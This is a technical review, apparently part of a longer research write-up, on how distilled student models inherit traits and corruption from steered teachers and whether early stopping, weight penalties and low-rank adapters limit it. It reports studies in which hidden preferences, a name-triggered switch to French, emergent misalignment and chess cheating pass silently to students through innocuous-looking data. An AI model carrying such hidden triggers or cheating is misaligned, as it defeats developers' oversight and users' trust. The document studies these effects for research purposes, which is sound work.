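A training example's gradient gives the direction in which that example would change the model. Blank and colleagues averaged gradients over 1,024 prompts and found that the cat lovers' lists pushed the model's activations along the teacher vector slightly more than neutral lists did. They call their evidence on the mechanism preliminary, but a simple calculation shows how such a weak push could come to dominate.

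Suppose example i pushes the model by cu + eᵢ. The common part cu has length c and the same direction u in every example. The remainder eᵢ has typical length σ and a direction unrelated to that of any other example. Over n examples, the common parts add up to nc. The remainders partly cancel, so their sum has a length of only about σ√n. If the common part of each example is 1% as long as the remainder, the totals in units of σ are:

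| Examples | Common part | Remainder | Cosine similarity of the total push with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.995 |

In a sarcasm dataset, the sarcasm contributes to the part the examples have in common, while a stray token in one answer and a wrong date in another contribute to the rest. With enough examples, the total push is mainly towards sarcasm, even if each flaw pushes much harder than the sarcasm in a single answer.

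The advantage comes from distinct examples rather than longer training, because a second pass over the same data doubles both totals and leaves their ratio unchanged. The calculation treats each gradient as fixed, but gradients change as the model learns. Once the student has learned the trait, the part of the gradient common to all examples shrinks, and the flaws it has not yet memorised make up more of the remaining gradient.

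A flaw that appears in only some examples can still build up like a trait. If 2% of the answers share a flaw, and each changes the weights fifty times as much as the sarcasm in one answer does, the flaw's total effect grows as fast as the sarcasm's. A few parameters with very large gradients can also outweigh the common signal. Blank and colleagues found that this happened with plain gradient descent but not with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps separately. However, researchers dispute how far transfer depends on the optimiser, low-rank updates and the amount of data.

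### When the steering itself causes the garbling

The averaging argument assumes that flaws in different answers are unrelated, which may be false for a steered teacher. Steering adds the same vector throughout an answer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how this makes activations drift away from the range that the model normally produces, so its text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. The stray tokens may differ from one garbled answer to the next, which makes them look like random corruption, but they all have the same cause.

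Students can learn a teacher's steering vector even when the vector has no meaning. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors and with vectors for traits such as pirate speech, then trained students on number lists the teachers wrote. For every vector, including the random ones, the similarity between the student's shift and the teacher's vector passed 0.5 within 1,000 steps. The students also predicted the steered lists better than the base model did. Visible traits transferred only when the vector clearly affected the teacher's behaviour.

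If steering garbles the teacher's text, a student that learns the vector may therefore produce garbled text too, including stray tokens that never appeared in its data. Blank and colleagues' results make this plausible but don't show that it happens, because they report no coherence scores for their students. The students' sample answers are readable. One student, trained only on numbers from a teacher told by a system prompt to be a pirate, described its typical day as "Arrr, plundering, drinking, map-reading, and womanizing." But prompted teachers seldom produce garbled text.

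The same vector can carry both a trait and a loss of coherence. Morgulis and Hewitt trained each vector to make a model say a particular sentence, and at high strength the model repeated that sentence whatever the prompt. The vectors they recovered from filtered number lists also caused repetition. At moderate strength, one made the model answer neutral questions by repeating that AI is superior to humans, although the lists contained only numbers.

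Discarding garbled answers may not stop the student from learning to garble. In the cat experiments, students trained on number lists filtered to remove every visible reference to cats, yet they still acquired the teacher's preference for cats. Readable answers from a strongly steered teacher could likewise transfer its steering vector to the student. But the number lists did nothing to discourage a preference for cats, whereas readable answers to ordinary questions directly train the student to write readably. The remaining risk of garbling is probably greatest on prompts unlike those in the training data.

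A student can also inherit a behaviour that appears only on certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on number sequences the teacher generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on no other prompts. A teacher's tendency to garble only answers about code might transfer in the same way.

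How garbled the student's text becomes also depends on the length of the vector it learns, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. Text quality can collapse suddenly as steering strength rises, as it did in Nadaf's steering experiment. A student that learns a shorter version of the teacher's vector might stay below the strength at which quality collapses.

Students often show the steered behaviour less than their teachers do. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues steered a model to cheat at chess, and it cheated in nearly every game. Students trained on its number sequences cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model. When teachers were steered equally strongly with random vectors, their students cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so the cheating came from the particular vector rather than from steering in general.

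Suppose a steered teacher gives sarcastic answers 95% of the time and garbled ones 30% of the time. At 70% of that steering strength, the rates are 85% and 5%, and in the base model they are 5% and 1%. A student that learns 70% of the vector would show 89% of the teacher's increase in sarcasm but only 14% of its increase in garbling. But the developer could get the same balance, and cleaner data, by steering the teacher less.

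### Steering strength and the usefulness of the data

Developers usually choose a steering strength by balancing the trait against coherence. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) selects the setting that expresses the trait most strongly while keeping mean coherence at or above 75 out of 100. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that when steering did introduce a concept into the text, fluency and instruction following dropped markedly. Prompting and supervised fine-tuning produced more relevant and more fluent text than steering. On instruction-tuned models, steering barely introduced the concept. These results favour prompting the teacher over steering it for any trait that a prompt can produce.

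Deshpande and colleagues tested whether steered text makes good training data. They took datasets for detecting four unwanted behaviours, replaced the real examples of each behaviour with steered ones, and trained a detector on each version. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations produced better training data than a prompted model. The best configuration did so for three of the four behaviours, but no configuration did so for toxicity.

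Data that showed the behaviour more strongly tended to produce worse detectors. The correlation between behaviour strength and detector performance was −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness (answering against the supplied documents). Combining behaviour and coherence in one score gave correlations of +0.38 and −0.05, and adding a measure of answer variety raised these to +0.43 and +0.27. Developers should therefore check variety as well as coherence, though even the combined score is only a modest guide.

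These detectors only classify text. A detector needs examples that resemble the natural behaviour, so exaggerated ones can make it perform worse. But a student meant to write very sarcastic text might benefit from exaggerated examples, as long as they are readable.

Cegin and colleagues had more success with a vector computed by contrasting human writing with machine-translated versions of the same text, which steered the teacher toward well-formed language. They generated reviews and topical texts in 11 languages and trained small classifiers on them. With no examples in the teacher's prompt, steering at an early layer improved the classifiers in 97.7% of cases. Steering also generally made the data more varied, whereas Deshpande and colleagues mostly found the opposite.

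That success depended on tuning the steering strength, which Cegin and colleagues chose separately for each combination of model, layer, language and task, using held-out data. When they used one strength for each model and layer, the share of cases that improved fell to 79.5%. A judge model rated the steered text slightly less fluent on average. A second kind of vector, which steered toward the target language itself, reduced fluency more, by about 10% at an early layer of the largest Llama model.

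Filtering for readable answers can also undo the developer's choice of steering strength, because it discards more of the strongly steered answers than the mildly steered ones. The developer could generate more answers at the strongest setting to restore the balance, but the readable ones may come mainly from prompts where steering had little effect. The developer could detect this by measuring trait strength again after filtering.

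### Comparing a steered teacher with its student

There is little direct evidence on whether a student is more or less coherent than its steered teacher. The most careful comparison measures accuracy instead. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered reasoning models with a vector that discourages them from rechecking their work. Vitenko kept the steered Qwen3-8B's shortest correct, finished solution to each of 6,268 mathematics questions. One student trained on these solutions, and a control student trained on the shortest correct solutions that the same model wrote without steering. The table gives each model's change in accuracy from the unsteered model, in percentage points.

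| Model | Mixed questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steered teacher | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Student trained on steered solutions | −0.85 | −1.44 |
| Student trained on unsteered solutions | −0.52 | −0.88 |

The student of the steered teacher learned the trait well. Its answers were 33.2% shorter than the base model's on mixed questions and 28.7% shorter on hard ones. It also lost more accuracy than its teacher, although every solution in its training data was correct.

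Steering may not have caused that extra loss, because the control student also became less accurate. The two students differed by 0.32 points on mixed questions and 0.56 on hard ones, and both differences could be due to chance. Vitenko trained each student once and notes that the design cannot separate the effects of steering, choosing the shortest solutions and the training itself.

Some of the loss may come from the trait itself rather than from corruption. Paragraphs that began with a doubt, such as "Wait", fell from 21.5 per solution to 1.7, and hard problems need some of those checks. The student lost 4.46 points on competition problems. Filtering for correct solutions cannot restore checks that the teacher left out.

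Vitenko also found consistent side effects from steering. On hard problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. The 235-billion-parameter model, when steered too strongly, reached the length limit in 39% of its attempts, often because it was looping. Keeping only finished, correct solutions removes endless loops but not correct solutions that switch language.

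*Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights*, a blog post about a weekend project, reports that a teacher steered toward evil scored 93.9 on the trait and 93.9 on coherence, while its student scored 89.1 on the trait and 93.2 on coherence. The student trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, not just on sampled text. These figures deserve little trust, because many values in the post's tables have consecutive digits, such as 23.456, 56.789 and 45.678, and look more like placeholders than measurements.

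Some methods avoid training on the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. *Steering the Teacher* (2026) applies this to reasoning models and reports that the student keeps the improvement from a steered teacher without being steered itself. The teacher's garbled answers never enter the data, but its probabilities reflect the steering vector, so the student could still learn the vector's side effects.

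A direct test would be to steer a teacher at several strengths, train one student on all its answers and another on only the readable ones, and then score all three for the trait and for coherence on new prompts. The test should also include a second teacher, steered with a random vector until it garbles as often as the first. If a student trained on only the second teacher's readable answers still garbled more than a student of an unsteered teacher, the garbling would have come from the vector rather than from visible errors in the text.

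## Early stopping and the order in which things are learned

A student learns some parts of its training data sooner than others. With early stopping, a developer keeps a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, from after the student has learned the trait but before it has learned the corruption. This requires no change to the data or the loss, but it works only if the student learns the trait first.

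The idea comes from image classification. In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and others showed that standard networks could fit a set of images even when every label was random. The same networks did well on new images when trained on correct labels, so being able to memorise did not stop them from learning general rules. Arpit and others found in the same year that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. In 2020, Liu and others called this the early-learning phenomenon, and found that restraining the first phase of training was crucial to stop networks memorising wrong labels later.

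### Why shared patterns come first

A simplified model explains the order. Assume that small changes in the weights change the outputs in proportion. Let r be the list of errors, target minus output, over all the training examples. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of each output with respect to the weights. With squared loss, ½|r|², a gradient step of size h changes the weights by hJᵀr and the outputs by hJJᵀr. The errors left after the step are

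r_new = (I − hJJᵀ) r

An eigenvector of JJᵀ is a pattern of errors across the examples that each step shrinks without changing its shape. If its eigenvalue is s, each step multiplies it by 1 − hs. After t steps, the model has fitted the fraction

1 − (1 − hs)^t

With h = 0.0005 and t = 10, this fraction is 99.9% for s = 1,000 and 0.5% for s = 1.

Eigenvalues this far apart arise naturally. Suppose m targets depend on the weights through the same gradient, which has length 1 and is orthogonal to the gradients of all other targets. The component they share then has eigenvalue m. A thousand answers that all call for sarcasm would give s = 1,000, while one odd token in one answer would give s = 1.

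| Examples that share the feature | Fitted after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

The sum of gradients in the previous section assumed that each gradient stays fixed. Here the errors shrink as the model learns, which shows when to stop training. After ten steps, the model has learned the sarcasm but has barely learned the single odd token.

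The order in which features are learned depends on how many examples share a feature and how easily the weights can produce it. The eigenvalue s grows with the square of the gradient's length, so a single target with a gradient ten times as long has s = 100. The order does not depend on whether the developer wants the feature. If all thousand sarcastic answers are also in capital letters, the student can learn the capitals as fast as the sarcasm, and early stopping cannot separate them.

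### A theorem for wrong labels

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that early stopping makes a small neural network with one hidden layer robust to wrong labels. The network starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on squared loss. The inputs fall into K tight clusters, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same correct label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes differ by at least δ. Up to a share ρ of the labels in each cluster may be wrong, and the errors need not be random.

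Suppose the fraction of wrong labels in each cluster, ρ, is at most δ/8, where δ is the gap between neighbouring class labels. If the clusters are also tight enough and the hidden layer is wide enough, the network very probably reaches a point in training where it gives the correct label to every input near a cluster centre, including the training examples with wrong labels. With two classes at −1 and 1, the gap is 2, so up to 25% of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With ten classes evenly spaced over the same range, the limit is only 2.8%. Random label noise doesn't change the best classifier for ten classes until 90% of the labels are wrong, so the theorem guarantees success in only a small part of the range where success is possible.

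The proof follows the spectral argument. The correct labels line up with the directions that have large singular values of J, whose squares are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, and the wrong labels line up with those that have small ones. Li and colleagues checked for this structure on 10,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars and found that only 10 to 20 singular values were more than a tenth of the largest.

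The theorem also shows that the distance between the weights at the stopping point and the initial weights grows at most roughly as the square root of K. To fit a wrong label, the network must give very different outputs to two nearly identical inputs. If the inputs are ε apart, the weights have to move a distance of order δ/ε, which is large when ε is small. Weights that fit the wrong labels are therefore far from the initial weights, which is also an argument for penalising that distance.

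In practice, early stopping works with much more noise than the theorem allows. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with half the labels replaced by random ones. After 200 epochs, the network reproduced the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did worse on new digits. When they stopped training early, it gave the true label for nearly 100% of the training images, including those with wrong labels.

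*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) removes two of the theorem's restrictions by analysing logistic loss, which is closer to a language model's loss, and by not treating the network as linear. A two-layer network first fits the correctly labelled examples and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. It later memorises many of the wrong labels, and its error on new inputs rises to at least half the smaller of the two flip rates. However, the new inputs in this proof contain noise copied from the training inputs, which triggers what the network has memorised.

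### What changes for a language model

Several of these assumptions don't hold for a pretrained language model. It does not start from random weights, and its earlier training determines which outputs are easy to produce. This helps the student learn sarcasm, which the base model can already write. But the base model can also repeat itself or switch languages, so the student may learn those faults quickly too.

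The loss and the optimiser also differ. Cross-entropy pushes up a token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it pushes up a stray token with p = 0.001 about ten times as hard as an ordinary one with p = 0.9. With Adam's scaling, the eigenvalues of JJᵀ alone no longer determine the order of learning.

Trait data also lacks the tight clusters with a single right label, because each prompt usually appears once and has many good answers. If most answers about code are garbled, the share of errors in that cluster is higher than the theorem could allow.

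The most serious difference is that language models sample their output. If 800 of 1,000 similar prompts have a clean answer, coded as 1, and the other 200 have a garbled one, coded as −1, the average target is 0.6. A model learns this average early in training and only later learns which 200 prompts had garbled answers. Stopping at the average is enough for a classifier, whose prediction depends only on the sign, but a language model stopped at the equivalent point still garbles a fifth of its answers at temperature 1.

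Early stopping can thus keep a student from memorising which answers were garbled while it still learns how often answers are garbled. The student can learn this overall rate as early as the trait, because the rate is a pattern across the whole dataset. The pattern is weaker when the garbled answers contain different stray tokens, since the student has to raise the probability of each token separately, but the answers still share a tendency to depart from the expected word.

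### Phases of learning in language models

BERT, a Google model that researchers often fine-tune to label text, shows the clearest phases of learning. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained it to find names in news articles after randomly permuting up to half the labels. In the first phase, performance rose quickly on both training and validation data. Performance then stayed level for several epochs, during which BERT gave mislabelled words their true labels. It did not memorise the errors until the third phase, when validation performance fell.

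Stopping anywhere on the plateau worked well. With 30% noise, validation performance there was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. More noise shortened the plateau, and a BERT with random initial weights had no plateau. However, a pretrained image network began memorising errors immediately, so pretraining does not always help.

Small generative models can show the same order. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong sums. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for almost all the additions with wrong sums, though it had not been trained on the correct sums for them. After step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong sums.

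At the end of training, the model reproduced the wrong sums it had memorised and still solved new additions almost perfectly. For the memorised sums, its second layer still computed many of the correct digits, and the final layers replaced them. A student can therefore memorise individual garbled answers without garbling new ones, so the training loss on corrupted examples is a poor measure of corruption on new prompts.

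In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger model, Google's PaLM 2-S. They sorted factual questions by how reliably the model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on one group at a time. They compared stopping at the best development score, after 5 to 10 epochs, with training for 50. The table gives accuracy on the same test questions.

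| Facts in the training data | Stopped early | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Answered correctly only with random sampling | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never answered correctly | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, a model trained on a mix of both was nearly as accurate as one trained with the unknown facts removed. But after 50 epochs of training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on facts the model had previously always answered correctly fell to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the early stopping point.

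These unknown facts were true, so they were not corruption. But like a false date in a sarcastic answer, they could not be predicted from the other examples or from what the base model had already learned. The result is therefore good evidence that early stopping can limit the damage from scattered factual errors. It is weaker evidence about garbled text, because a model can learn to garble its answers in general.

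Memorisation in BERT and PaLM took several epochs, whereas trait fine-tuning often lasts only one to three. Such a run may end before much memorisation begins, in which case stopping it sooner would mainly weaken the trait.

### Traits and side effects across checkpoints

Recent checkpoint studies mostly track consistent side effects, especially emergent misalignment. The largest, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code and tested them for harmful attitudes and untruthfulness at intervals during a run of about 40 steps. It compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

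They looked for the last checkpoint with no statistically significant side effect. In the seven runs that later became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. The next table shows how often early stopping avoided a side effect while keeping at least 90% of the task performance, including in a second experiment with reckless medical advice.

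| Training data | Side effect | Avoided with at least 90% of the task kept |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned attitudes | 5 of 7 cases |
| Insecure code | Untruthful answers | 11 of 13 cases |
| Reckless medical advice | Misaligned attitudes | 0 of 12 cases |
| Reckless medical advice | Untruthful answers | 4 of 6 cases |

The medical models became misaligned after learning only 38.6% of the task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the similarity between medical advice and the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety. Even with code, two runs became untruthful when they had learned only 5.9% and 0% of the task. A student trained to be sarcastic might likewise become rude at the same time, because sarcasm and rudeness are so similar. A "safe" checkpoint could still have a side effect too small to be significant in 720 answers.

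If a developer cannot save checkpoints, a lower learning rate can have a similar effect to early stopping. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, at 3% of the default rate. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance and lost 76.5% of the misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Misalignment generally grew as the training loss fell, and none of the schedules gave clearly better alignment at the same or a lower loss. Financial advice resembles the medical case more than the code case, because the harmful content of the training answers is close to what the test measures.

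How well other restraints work can also depend on when training ends. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains internal features associated with misalignment. This prevented misalignment for one epoch, but it returned with continued training. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences against learning an evil persona, measuring the persona every 50 steps. With a steering vector added during training, the persona appeared early and then levelled off. With prompts that asked for the persona during training, it rose gradually. The final scores were almost equal, at 33.3 and 31.6 out of 100, but a comparison at an early checkpoint could have favoured the prompts.

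A model can learn a visible style very quickly. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 1,024 mathematics solutions that a teacher model had written in French. Within 100 steps, the share of English questions it answered in French rose from 5.5% to over 90%. The French was an unwanted side effect here, but a developer who wanted it could have stopped training early. A model may learn sarcasm just as fast if it is equally consistent in the training data.

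Weaker traits can behave less predictably. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tracked hidden animal preferences, which sometimes spiked and then reversed. Stopping when validation loss levelled off did not prevent the student from acquiring them. Preferences also drifted during training on neutral data, and the drift was larger for animals that the base model already named often. A change at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence unless it exceeds the change in a model trained on neutral data.

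Surface features can distort these curves too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Differences in response length explained most of the effect, and the rapid realignment disappeared when the lengths were equalised. A trait dataset could have a similar problem if its garbled answers are longer than its clean ones.

### Choosing the stopping point

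The usual rule is to stop when performance on held-out validation data no longer improves. If the validation data comes from the same teacher, it contains the same corruption. For classifiers, this often does little harm. Suppose there are c classes and noise replaces a share η of the labels evenly with other classes. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* relates a classifier's error rate on clean labels, R, to its error rate on noisy ones:

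R_noisy = R(1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

With ten classes and 36% label noise, checkpoints with clean error rates of 5% and 15% have error rates of 39% and 45% when measured against the noisy labels. The better checkpoint still scores better, although both look poor.

Only even noise of this kind guarantees the same ranking for every set of classifiers. In one test with uneven noise, choosing the depth of a decision tree by noisy accuracy lowered clean accuracy by 18 percentage points. Noisy validation worked much better for neural networks, giving results close to those of clean validation in 93% of the settings tested. But early stopping did not always help. On CIFAR-10 with uneven noise, training to the end beat stopping by noisy validation for all six loss functions.

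Researchers can use a clean test set to check how well validation on noisy labels works. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports three accuracies on clean data for each run: the best at any epoch, the average over the last few epochs, and the accuracy at the epoch that noisy validation selects. If accuracy at the selected epoch is well below the best, the validation rule is the cause.

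For text, loss on noisy validation data can favour the wrong checkpoint. Suppose 90% of the validation answers have the right word at some position, and the other 10% have one of a thousand equally likely stray tokens. Checkpoint A gives the right word a probability of 99.9% and splits the other 0.1% evenly among the stray tokens. Checkpoint B gives the right word 90% and splits the other 10% in the same way. B has the lower validation loss, even though sampling from it produces a stray token far more often.

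| Checkpoint | Stray tokens when sampling | Loss on noisy validation data | Loss on clean validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.38 nats | 0.001 nats |
| B | 10% | 1.02 nats | 0.105 nats |

The noisy data favours B because B matches its rate of corruption. Measuring accuracy on the noisy data does not solve the problem, because both checkpoints rank the right word first and so score the same. Noisy validation data can still show when a student memorises particular training errors, since those errors do not recur in the held-out answers. To detect a general tendency to garble answers, the developer needs clean validation answers or a direct test of what the student writes.

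A few hundred hand-checked answers may be enough for a clean validation set if they show the trait at full strength. If the checker keeps only mild answers because the strongest ones are garbled, the validation loss will be lowest at a checkpoint where the trait is weak.

It is safer to test each checkpoint directly, by sampling answers at temperature 1 and scoring the trait and coherence separately. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses this kind of scoring for its final models. A judge rates the trait on a five-point scale and separately marks whether an answer has collapsed into loops, foreign script or a failure to answer. The collapse marks detect severe garbling but would miss a single stray token or a false date.

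Training loss is a poor substitute for this test. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares warning signs on 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerously misaligned. A monitor based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. A monitor that tracked seven alignment-related traits missed 1.8% and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe checkpoints.

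The samples have to be large enough to detect rare corruption. If 2% of 200 answers are garbled, the standard error is about one percentage point, so 2% is hard to distinguish from 4%. With 2,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.3 points. The developer should also report the chosen checkpoint's scores on new prompts, because the best of many noisy scores is probably partly luck.

### When the order reverses

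A model can learn a rare trait after it has learned the corruption in its data. In the calculation above, a trait in 20 examples is 63% learned after 100 steps, while a stray token in 100 examples is 99% learned. A developer who wants sarcasm only in answers about politics could have this problem if few of the training questions are about politics. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT did not predict a rare type of name at all until it had about 25 training examples of that type, and that it needed about 100 to do well.

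A model can also learn a trait late even when the trait isn't rare, as happened with the preference for peacocks in Blank and colleagues' experiments. A more extreme case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. Stopping training at the first sign of memorisation would prevent the network from learning the rule.

Models memorise label errors early when the errors follow a pattern. *NoiseBench* (2024) compares simulated label errors with real ones from crowd workers, automatic labelling and language models. The models it tested memorised simulated errors late, as BERT did, but memorised real errors immediately. Real errors tend to follow from features of the text, which makes them easier to learn. This is a concern for synthetic data because a teacher model's mistakes are seldom as random as the noise in most experiments. Models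 can memorise even isolated errors early. Tänzer and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which older language models memorised single unusual sequences in the first phase of training.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing knowledge before the model learns anything new. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on facts about new people quickly lost accuracy on people they had learned about earlier, and learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts into the training data helped only partly. If a developer trying to teach new facts stopped training early, the model would have learned few of them, but much of the damage to its earlier knowledge would already be done.

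The order may therefore differ between datasets, and a developer can find it with a trial run. If garbling reaches its final level while the trait is still rising, stopping earlier will reduce the trait more than the garbling, and the developer will need to change the data or the loss function.

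## Weight penalties, low-rank updates and the amount of data

Early stopping keeps a student close to the base model by ending training before the weights have moved far. A developer can also let training finish while restraining the weights directly, either by penalizing changes to them or by allowing changes in only a few directions.

### Penalising distance from the starting weights

Hu and colleagues penalise the distance between a network's weights θ and their values before training, θ₀. With squared loss, training then minimises

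½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (r/2)|θ − θ₀|²

where f(xᵢ) is the output for example i, yᵢ is its label, and r sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose m examples all call for the same change of one unit and depend on the weights through the same gradient, which has length 1. Moving the weights a distance a along that gradient changes all m outputs by a. The total cost is m(1 − a)²/2 + ra²/2, which is lowest at a = m/(m + r). The penalty for moving is the same however many examples benefit, so a large movement pays off for a thousand examples but not for one. In general, the network fits the fraction

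s/(s + r)

of any pattern with eigenvalue s, the same quantity that sets the speed of learning under early stopping. The table uses r = 10 and compares the penalty with an early stop after 109 steps of size 0.0005, chosen so that both methods fit about two thirds of a feature that 20 examples share.

| Examples that share the feature | Fitted with the penalty | Fitted with the early stop |
|---|---|---|
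| 1,000 | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 5.3% |

Early stopping separates common features from rare ones a little more sharply than the penalty does, but with the penalty the developer doesn't have to stop training at the right moment. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, validation accuracy rose almost steadily to the end of training.

The calculation assumes that outputs change in proportion to the weights. This is nearly true of a very wide network, because its weights barely move during training. The dot product of two inputs' gradients then measures how strongly training on one input affects the other, and is called the neural tangent kernel. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and k(x, X) the list of values between a new input x and the training inputs. Hu and colleagues prove that training with the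 penalty ends at

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + rI)⁻¹y

This is kernel ridge regression, a standard method in statistics. Setting r to zero gives a network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

They also prove a guarantee for clean data. Suppose there are two classes and the noise flips each label with probability p, which is below one half. If y now stands for the correct labels of the n training examples, the error rate on clean data is, with high probability, at most about

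(√r/2) √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) + C√(p/r)/(1 − 2p)

where C is a constant, and some smaller terms vanish as n grows. The left-hand term is the damage that the penalty does to the correct pattern, and the right-hand term is the noise that still gets through. A stronger penalty increases the damage and reduces the noise. If the correct labels are easy for the kernel to fit, yᵀK⁻¹y stays small, and letting r grow slowly with n drives both terms toward zero. The factor 1/(1 − 2p) is 1.7 when 20% of the labels are wrong, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the noise approaches one half.

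A variant of the method also worked on a 34-layer network, which Hu and colleagues note is probably outside the range that the theory covers. The variant gives each example an extra trainable number to absorb the error in its label, then discards these numbers. In very wide networks, it gives the same result as the distance penalty. With 60% of the labels wrong on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the 34-layer network reached 83.9% accuracy at the end of training, compared with 78.7% for early stopping.

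For a language model, θ₀ is the base model's weights. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights toward zero, so applying it strongly to the full model would erase the base model's knowledge. With LoRA, weight decay pulls the model toward θ₀ instead, because an adapter of zero leaves the base model unchanged.

As with early stopping, the guarantee covers only which class the network ranks first. A general tendency to garble answers is a pattern with a large s, so the penalty preserves it along with the sarcasm.

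### A hidden preference under regularisation

The theory predicts that constraining the weights should preserve a trait that all the examples share. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Lawrence Feng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a much stronger effect. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. Students named the cat as their favourite animal in 3% of answers after full fine-tuning, but in 87% after training with a rank-1 adapter. Transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256, and preferences for owls, dogs and dolphins followed the same trend.

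Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference. They excluded any learning rate at which fewer than 90% of a student's open-ended answers were prose. The student behind the 87% figure therefore wrote mostly prose, but they used coherence only as a condition for inclusion and did not compare it across ranks. When they instead chose the learning rate by loss on held-out number sequences, as a developer might, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins. The owl and dog preferences hardly transferred at any rank.

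They then tested whether explicit penalties could replace a low rank. After each optimiser step with learning rate η, an L2 penalty of strength λ multiplies every entry of the LoRA matrices by 1 − ηλ. An L1 penalty moves every entry toward zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. Each result in the table comes from a single run on 10,000 cat-lover sequences. "Effective rank" is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the weight update.

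| Student | Names the cat | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, no penalty | 62% | 4.3 |
| Rank 128, no penalty | 0% | 36.6 |
| Rank 128, L1 penalty | 80% | 21.0 |
| Rank 128, L2 penalty | 78% | 1.4 |
| Rank 256, L1 penalty | 71% | 44.8 |
| Rank 256, L2 penalty | 79% | 1.6 |

The L2 penalty reduced a rank-256 update to little more than one direction, probably because it was applied to the factors A and B. For a given product BA, the smallest possible value of ½(|A|² + |B|²) is the sum of the product's singular values, which measure the update's size in each direction. Penalising that sum tends to remove weak directions and keep strong ones, whereas an L2 penalty on a full weight matrix only shrinks all its directions.

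These penalties were much stronger than ordinary weight decay. The L2 strengths that Feng and colleagues tried shrink the adapter by 0.05% to 20% per step at the peak learning rate. A common default of 0.01, at a learning rate of 0.0002, would shrink it by less than 0.1% over the whole run of about 450 steps, so a developer who keeps the default is applying almost no penalty.

In one of two other experiments that used ordinary text, Gemma 3 4B students trained on a teacher's answers to everyday instructions, after filters had removed references to the teacher's favourite subject. When that subject was Catholicism, a rank-8 LoRA student named it in 54% of its answers to test questions and a rank-256 student in 26%. An L2 penalty raised the rank-256 figure to 52%. Penalties had much less effect on full fine-tuning, where the figure rose from 14% to at most 21%.

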